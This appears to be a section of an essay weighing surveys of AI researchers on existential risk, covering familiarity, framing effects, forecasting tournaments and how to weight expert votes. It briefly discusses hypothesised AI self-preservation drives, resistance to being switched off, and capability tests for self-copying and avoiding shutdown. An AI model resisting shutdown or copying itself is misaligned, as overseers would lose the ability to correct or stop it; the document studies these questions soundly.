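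A researcher might understandably think this, because she regularly hears strangers describe her work in ways she doesn't recognise. The question was also about "people", which most respondents probably took to mean the public. She could hold the opinion after reading everything on the subject, or use it as a reason to read nothing. If she is sure that worry comes from ignorance, she has little reason to look up the arguments, so she won't find out that some of the people who worry know the systems as well as she does. Grace and colleagues don't report how answers to this question varied with prior thought, which would help to distinguish these cases.

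### Field's survey of familiarity

People who worry about AI often make the mirror-image complaint, that researchers who dismiss the risk don't know the research on it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by measuring what respondents knew instead of asking how much they had thought. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

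Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the study. Field acknowledges that people interested in the topic may have been more likely to respond. The opposite bias is also possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

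Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were these:

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue what people want | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
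| Instrumental convergence | Different goals giving a system reason to take the same steps, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The study's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and the other 79% includes people who knew a little about it or had only heard of it. Since 63% fell into the bottom two categories, the remaining 37% knew at least a little, so at least 37% had heard of the term.

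People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Among the same respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. Many of them presumably do this every week. Similarly, a researcher can understand why a system might resist being switched off without knowing what safety researchers call it. 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though far fewer knew the term for the argument.

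Taken with the AI Impacts figures, this puts the share of unengaged researchers between about a quarter and nearly two-thirds. The lower figure counts those who admit to having thought little about the subject. The upper figure counts everyone who can't say what instrumental convergence is, and is surely too high for the reason just given.

### How familiarity relates to opinion

Field found that opinions tended to cluster. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Others tended to see future AI as an agent that people might fail to control. The table gives the correlation between familiarity with three safety terms and agreement with five statements. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings rise exactly in line with each other, −1 means that one falls exactly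 in line as the other rises, and 0 means no such relationship.

| Familiarity with | AIs will be tools without goals | Catastrophic risks are overstated | We can always turn AIs off | Self-preservation drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
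| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Most of these correlations are in the direction the complaint predicts, but they are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. For the largest, −0.30, this is 9%, so familiarity as Field measured it leaves 91% of the variation in opinions about the off switch unexplained. The study's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly" goes with lower concern overstates the link.

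Field's chart also marks too many of the correlations as statistically significant. For example, it stars the correlation of 0.17, but his appendix gives a correlation of that size between two other answers a p-value of 0.12, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Going by the appendix's p-values, about four of the fifteen correlations would be significant.

The last column doesn't fit the complaint well. How well respondents knew any of the terms was practically unrelated to whether they agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% did agree. But 43% also agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing estimates of 50% could reasonably hold both views.

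Technical knowledge sometimes went with less concern. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised way of modelling dependencies among many variables, were more likely to agree that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). That is almost as large as the biggest correlation for any safety term. The correlations in Field's data are too weak to show either that sceptics are ignorant of safety research or that worried respondents are ignorant of machine learning.

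The group differences are also based on very few people. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else, but that 15% is three or four people. The well-informed group probably includes most of the safety researchers, whose average agreement was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the ten rated the statements. If so, an average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed. If all seven were in the well-informed group, agreement among the rest of that group would be a little over 20%. Among researchers who don't work on safety, the informed would still agree less often than the uninformed, but a couple of different answers could change that gap a lot.

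### The reading test

Field also tested whether reading about the risk changes minds. Each respondent rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

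Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptical researchers only need someone to explain the argument to them. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would usually miss any effect smaller than about one point on a five-point scale, although measuring each person twice makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is far too little time to turn a snap judgment into a considered one, and someone who has already met a short version of the argument would learn little from another.

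Some of the written comments were both quick and specific. One respondent compared a text's extrapolations to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a human. The respondent may have thought of this comparison at once, but others can examine the step it criticizes. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", from which a colleague can't learn where the argument fails.

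### Three explanations for the same correlation

In both surveys, respondents who had engaged more with the topic were somewhat more concerned. Learning about the risk may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about it, as Grace and colleagues point out, and this alone could produce a large difference.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. Half of them study the subject, as do a tenth of the other 800, and nobody changes their mind. Then 100 of the 180 who have studied it are worried (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 who haven't (12%). A survey would find a far bigger gap than Field or AI Impacts did, even though studying the subject had no effect on anyone's views.

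A researcher's colleagues could also influence both her familiarity with alignment and her concern about AI risk, so that the two rise or fall together without either causing the other. If she joins a group that discusses alignment over lunch, she will pick up the vocabulary and the prevailing opinion, but she won't pick up either in a group that treats the subject as a joke.

Following the same researchers for several years would help separate these explanations, though all three could be partly true. If learning raises concern, unworried people who go on to study the subject should become more worried than similar people who don't. If concern instead leads people to read more, earlier worry should predict later reading, and the reading should have little effect on how worried they are. If social circles matter most, researchers' opinions should shift when they move to a different laboratory,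 whatever they read.

Assigning the reading at random would give even clearer evidence, as long as the reading took weeks instead of minutes and participants' views were checked months later. The reading list would have to include the best sceptical work. Otherwise a rise in concern might only show that people move towards whichever side they hear, and a course of only sceptical papers would probably lower concern.

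### What researchers say on hearing the argument

Interviewers can reply to a researcher's objection and hear the response, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. In March 2022 Vael Gates held structured interviews with around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. According to Field, who transcribed 42 of the interviews, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred material written for them by other machine learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. This fits the good reception of Russell's excerpt, since Russell co-wrote a leading AI textbook. How willing researchers are to engage with an argument seems to depend partly on who makes it and in what style, neither of which affects whether it is sound.

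Field used a language model to identify the interviewees' main objections, then turned the nine most common into the statements for his survey, wording some of them positively. The interviewees' objections therefore included that advanced AI is too far away, that existing methods won't produce it, that AI will remain a tool, that people can switch it off, and that safety work wastes time. All but the last still had considerable support among Field's respondents. 42% agreed that advanced AI is too far away, 37% that AI will remain a tool, and 35% that people can switch it off, while only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AI that surpasses humans.

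Field doesn't report how many of Gates's interviewees gave up an objection after hearing the answer to it. Field's own survey is a rough substitute, because people who know the literature have presumably met the usual answers. Agreement with the off-switch objection fell the most as familiarity rose, and apparently no safety researcher accepted it. Agreement with the objection that advanced AI is too far away fell less, and its correlation with familiarity with instrumental convergence was only −0.14, which could easily be chance.

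The literature on instrumental convergence is about whether a system would let people switch it off, but doesn't cover when such a system will exist. A researcher could fully understand the argument and still think it describes machines of the distant future. To judge when those machines will arrive, she would need a forecast, and researchers have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

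### Changed and unchanged minds

Individual researchers' accounts of why they did or didn't change their minds about AI are useful in the same way as medical case reports, which doctors publish when a patient reacts to a treatment in an unexpected way. A case report can establish that something happens and suggest why, but it can't show how often it happens.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer believed it. His earlier lack of concern therefore rested largely on a forecast, which he revised after seeing what new systems could do. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, has said he paid little attention to catastrophic risk before ChatGPT, although he had come across the arguments, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. These accounts show that outstanding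 researchers can set the risk aside for years without examining it closely. They don't show that most sceptics have done so, or that Hinton and Bengio judge the risk well now. People also tend to remember their reasons for changing their minds as neater than they were.

People who work on safety inside AI companies have usually thought about the arguments for longer. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes twelve filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published in 2026 by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and calls that absurdly high.

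The interviews also suggest that someone can really believe such numbers without resigning, contrary to a popular inference. Whether they stay depends on what they think they can achieve inside the company as well as on how dangerous they think AI is. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

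Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, with too many members of safety teams. It had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. For both reasons, counting how many of the 12 are worried would be pointless. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. This is good advice, and it applies equally to employees who play down the danger.

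Other people who know the subject well remain sceptical. According to Field, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe effectively zero. He has argued about it in public for years, so his estimate probably reflects more thought than that of a colleague who thinks the question is silly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong.

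Khlaaf's objection works well against undated warnings. It works less well against Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gives extinction within ten years a chance of more than 10%. Ten years without extinction wouldn't prove him wrong, but no single outcome can disprove a probability short of certainty, including a sceptic's 1%. She can fairly demand that he name the intermediate steps, so that others can check whether they occur.

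These cases give little reason to expect that studying the question brings agreement. Field also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has written extensively on AI safety and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, at the opposite extreme from LeCun. They can't both be close to the truth, so at least one of them is badly wrong despite years spent on the question.

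## Experiments with rewording and structured debate

One way to examine a judgment that nobody can check yet is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. For example, an experienced radiologist should read a scan the same way whether the referring doctor asks how likely the patient is to have cancer or how likely the patient is to be fine. If such a change in wording alters the answer, psychologists call it a framing effect.

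Skilled intuition should survive rewording because it comes from cues in the situation, which new wording doesn't change. Someone with no stored answer has to make one up, partly from the question itself, so the question's units or examples can influence the number she gives.

The rewording test is more useful for exposing weak judgments than for confirming good ones. Someone who answers 5% to every question about disasters gives stable answers but shows no skill. Large swings between wordings count against an estimate, whether it is high or low, but only if the wordings ask about the same thing, since otherwise the answers should differ.

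### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace and colleagues built this test into the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 they randomly split respondents into two groups for every question about timing. One group saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other group saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability of HLMI within each.

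The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The first group therefore thought HLMI was more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, and the second group did not. Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap, because the second format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The published date of 2047 combines both formats. The first alone would have given 2040, and the second 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the combined forecast's 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

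Respondents may have taken a hint from the question. Someone shown periods of up to 40 years may assume 40 years is a sensible length of time to consider and spread her probabilities across it, while someone who has to supply the years herself may choose a smaller round number.

### All tasks or all occupations

The survey also asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how any occupation could be left once machines can do every task this well. But respondents gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations only by 2116. The gap was even larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

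Grace and colleagues don't know what explains this, and they don't call all of it a framing effect. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Some may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks.

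The preliminary questions could explain much of the difference between the forecasts, but that wouldn't make the shorter one reliable. If picturing one occupation that is hard to automate adds decades to a person's estimate, people who gave the earlier date probably hadn't pictured one. A considered judgment would have taken the hardest occupations into account whether or not the survey mentioned them.

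Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years in the combined forecast for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. Because the estimate draws on progress that respondents have seen first-hand, it is slight evidence for the earlier date. But reaching human level in one speciality is easier than automating every job.

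### Rewording the question about extinction

The extinction probabilities look steadier than the dates, since the median was 5% or 10% for all three direct questions in 2023. However, this was an easy test of consistency because all three questions asked for a percentage in nearly the same words. Two of them also added something that could reasonably change the answer, either a cause (human inability to control AI) or a deadline (100 years).

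A bigger change of format had a bigger effect. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, but they gave extinction or similar disempowerment a mean of 16.2% in a general question. One would expect the first number to be higher, because assuming that HLMI exists should raise the risk and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. A few respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, but many probably gave a lower number in the first case because they also had to leave room for four other outcomes.

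### Percentages and odds

The largest known framing effect on this subject comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates. According to Grace and colleagues, people gave lower estimates of existential risk from AI when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. The median estimate was 5% without the examples and about 1 in 15 million with them, a 750,000-fold difference.

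It isn't clear whether the examples or the switch from percentages to odds accounted for most of the effect. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. One pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are seldom tiny, and odds of one in a million used for lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" could answer 1% or one in a million, depending on which scale she is given.

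The Institute did not run this experiment on AI experts. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among the experts in the Institute's tournament, most of whom already held well-considered views, and among forecasters used to working with probabilities.

That is plausible, but the typical respondent to an AI Impacts survey is not a professional forecaster and has not thought a great deal about extinction. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they think technical training may reduce it. Even a far smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered researchers' estimates only tenfold, a median of 5% would become 0.5%, and a headline about a 1-in-200 chance would give readers a different impression.

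As counterevidence, Grace and colleagues mention that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, even though they presumably had more practice with very small probabilities. But this doesn't show how any of these people would have answered in odds.

Answers of 0% have the same problem. A colleague who types 0 may mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a percentage question doesn't distinguish them.

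### Can the ranking be steadier than the number?

A defender of the surveys can reply that people often know which of two things is larger without knowing the size of either. A cook can tell that one oven runs hotter than another and still be badly wrong about both temperatures. Similarly, a researcher might reliably judge that AI is more dangerous than asteroids, or more dangerous than it seemed last year, while the number she gives depends on the question's format.

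The dates give this reply some support. Even with the 2023 question format that produced later dates, respondents put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The forecasts therefore moved earlier whichever 2023 format one uses, although the dates themselves are unreliable. A bias of about the same size every year would largely cancel out in such comparisons.

Giving different numbers when a question is reworded can also be a sensible response to ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, three sides that may or may not have stars, and two that do not. A person could say 1/6 when asked how confident she is that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. The first figure counts only the side she is sure has a star, and the second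 counts every side that might have one.

This defends the person, but not the use of her number. If her evidence supports anything from 1/6 to 4/6, the accurate answer is the whole range, and a headline that gives only one end would mislead. This defense also doesn't apply to the two formats for dates, because respondents were asked about ordinary probability in both.

Testing the reply properly would require asking AI researchers about several dangers in both percentages and odds, then checking whether the dangers ranked in the same order. The public survey, as reported, shows only how much the estimates changed.

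### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Rewording a question tests whether an irrelevant change affects the answer. A good judgment should still respond to relevant information, such as a strong argument the person hadn't heard before. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters spent about four months exchanging reasons and trying to persuade one another.

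Rewarding people for such forecasts is difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. Correct predictions of extinction also can't be rewarded, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money therefore went to people who persuaded others, correctly predicted smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, or guessed what other participants would forecast.

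In reciprocal scoring, participants are scored on how well they guess other people's forecasts. A participant who expects the others to be careful and well informed has a reason to work out her own best estimate of the truth, because it is a good guide to what they will say. But the method can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares, and it may reward a person for sensing which answer her group considers respectable.

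80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' median is much less certain. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for it, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median.

Knowledge of AI may not explain the difference between the two groups. Experts on nuclear and biological risks, who had no special knowledge of AI, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, close to the AI experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This could reflect a general view of how fragile civilisation is, or just a habit of choosing larger numbers.

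The figures that readers quoted under the announcement fit the idea that people's rankings of risks are more stable than their numerical estimates. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, and the relevant experts put it at 0.55%. Both groups rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, even though the experts' estimates were roughly eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups may have agreed about which danger is greater but used the probability scale differently. They may also have read the same literature, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right.

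Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People who do that are less likely to be embarrassed when no result will soon show whether they were right.

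They support this by pointing out that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is evidence of bias, since it could be checked and was wrong. The forecasting pattern is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only past some threshold of capability would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. An overconfident sceptic would benefit just as much from the lack of embarrassing feedback on long-range forecasts.

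Participants who commented on the announcement also gave practical explanations, describing long written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For these reasons, the four months may have involved less real debate than a few good conversations would have.

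People disagree about how much the AI experts had thought about the risk beforehand. The employee quoted above said that most of them had considered views. But a participant in the Institute's next study wrote in an online discussion that many of the AI experts seemed to have thought about the subject hardly more than a typical AI researcher. The participant later added a note that they were less sure of this.

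About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and who often discuss AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The figure isn't specific to AI experts, but many of the experts had probably heard the arguments before, and people who go to such meetups may be unusually worried. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary machine learning researchers would say after four months of thought.

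### The adversarial collaboration

The tournament covered many subjects and left the disagreement about AI largely unexplained, so the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023, and the Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group had eleven subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

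Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
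| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but debate may have contributed little to the drop. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

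The two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

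A single discovery can do little to close the gap between a sceptic and someone more worried, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each is. In an example from the study, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some worrying discovery by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if the discovery came and lower it to 0.41% if it did not (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). The discovery would more than triple her estimate but still leave her far below someone who puts the risk at 20%.

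The last two rows of the table show how much the estimates depend on which event a question describes. The groups' estimates for 2100 differed more than 150-fold, but they were almost the same when the question covered a thousand years and a much wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% for 2100 therefore doesn't mean she thinks AI is nearly harmless, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

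### Why so few people moved

The participants may have already weighed the main objections, in which case hearing them again shouldn't have changed their estimates much. Small changes are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that, among scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. On this reading, the participants' estimates were carefully considered from the start, and the lack of change is no reason to doubt them.

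Debate may also have failed to address what the estimates depended on. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The question that each side found most informative tended to matter little to the other, but both sides thought that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be highly informative.

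The second reading explains more of the detail. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and some concerned participants responded to a change in public attention. Both sides seemed willing to revise their views in response to events, but eight weeks of argument had almost no effect. This makes sense if they mainly disagreed about how much such arguments can establish, because more arguments of the same kind can't settle that.

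The two readings are compatible, since someone can reach a settled view by careful thought and still rely on a general outlook that she can't fully justify. On either reading, surviving debate doesn't prove skill. The final estimates of 0.12% and 20% both survived dozens of hours of criticism, and at most one of them can be close to the truth. The tournament's resolved questions don't help us choose between the outlooks, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

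These results also weaken the claim, made by people on both sides, that unengaged researchers would agree with them if they looked into the subject. Participants who looked into it for weeks ended up about where they began. But the organisers deliberately picked people who disagreed strongly, and a researcher who typed 5% without much thought might change their mind more easily.

### The missing comparison

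No published study seems to have asked AI researchers for instant estimates, given them time to work through the arguments, and then asked them again. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration recruited people willing to spend weeks on the subject. Field's reading test included ordinary researchers, but the reading took them less than five minutes.

The nearest substitute is the survey at the Harvard event in March 2026. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, then about 35 minutes of conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, then questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers that 89 people gave before and after:

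| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved more. This is what one would expect if people who know little about the subject give provisional answers and people who know it well have settled ones. It is also some evidence for the first reading of the adversarial collaboration.

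The result doesn't show that the newcomers' second answers were better. They had spent an hour with one well-prepared advocate, who also helped run the survey, and a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Their confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than any other group's, although an hour is hardly enough to master the subject. Only ten participants described themselves as experts, not necessarily as AI researchers, and just two of them changed their answer.

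A proper experiment would give researchers the case for both sides and include a comparison group that answers the same question twice, a few weeks apart, with no discussion in between. If the comparison group's answers changed about as much as the other researchers' answers, most of the change would be noise in how people pick a number. If the comparison group's answers stayed about the same while the others changed, the first answers would at least have been real opinions, and the researchers who heard both sides would have changed them for a reason.

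## How much weight a quick opinion deserves in a count

A survey that reports one figure for all its respondents usually gives the same weight to a researcher who has studied AI risk for years and to one who considered it for ten seconds. Weighting their answers differently is fairly simple mathematically, but it requires an estimate of how accurate each person is, which nobody has for catastrophic risk.

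### When an answer is evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an official thinks the danger from AI has a 20% chance of being serious, so her odds are 1 to 4. A researcher then tells her he is worried. If he had a 60% chance of saying so if the danger is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, the ratio is 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of about 27%.

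If he would be equally likely to say it in either world, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay the same. Hearing from a thousand more people like him wouldn't change her odds either, because each answer would also multiply them by 1.

A person's habits also affect the ratio. A researcher who dismisses almost every strange-sounding danger might dismiss AI risk 95% of the time if it were not serious and 90% of the time if it were. His dismissal has a ratio of 0.90/0.95, and lowers the official's estimate only from 20% to 19%. But if he said he was worried, the ratio would be 0.10/0.05, or 2, and her estimate would rise to 33%. Similarly, a person who finds every new technology alarming tells her little by being alarmed about AI, and much more by being relaxed about it.

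Researchers' opinions should get more weight than other people's only if researchers are significantly more likely than novices to be right. The philosopher Mizrahi discusses this as a condition for an expert's judgment to count as evidence at all. That seems too strict for a single opinion, because a novice who does better than chance also provides some evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies likelihood ratios to agreement. Suppose that X believes a claim H, and that Y believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

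[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does and H is false)]

The left-hand fraction measures what the official learns from X alone. Y's agreement adds something only if the right-hand fraction is above 1, which means that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's devoted follower agrees with him either way, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but is equally likely to adopt the right ones and the wrong ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If everyone in a laboratory picked up the prevailing opinion of AI risk from colleagues in this way, ten of them dismissing it would be little more informative than one.

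In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's general principle about dependent opinions is false and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement can be informative. If several capable people each checked a colleague's past work before adopting her opinion, their agreement is evidence that she is reliable, which the official may not have known.

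### Weighting votes

Suppose that each researcher answers yes or no to the question of whether the danger is serious, and that she has the same probability *p* of being right whichever answer is correct. A "yes" from her then has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the researchers' answers are independent of one another, their ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

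log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that a weighted vote gives a group its best chance of choosing correctly when the votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the formula above for the weights and credit it to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

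With natural logarithms, a person who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, and the weights for 52%, 65% and 90% are about 0.08, 0.62 and 2.2. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) considers two experts who are both better than chance. When they disagree, the more accurate one always decides, so the pair is right exactly as often as that expert alone. But enough weak votes can outweigh a strong one, and it takes eight people with 52% accuracy to outvote one person with 65% accuracy.

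Researchers read the same papers and news and talk to one another, so their answers are unlikely to be independent. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than respondents with one from North America. The true date can't depend on where a respondent studied, so background must influence some of these answers.

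*r* measures how far people's errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if everyone makes the same error. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent experts who would be as informative as *n* correlated ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.2, a survey of any size is worth no more than five independent experts. Even if *r* is 0.01, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be worth about 97 independent experts.

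### An invented survey

In a hypothetical vote, 100 researchers judge whether the danger is serious. Ten of them have worked through the main arguments and are right about such questions 65% of the time. They vote 7 to 3 that the danger is serious. The other 90 haven't worked through the arguments and are right 52% of the time. They vote 60 to 30 that it isn't serious. A newspaper that counted every vote equally would report that researchers dismiss the danger by 63 to 37.

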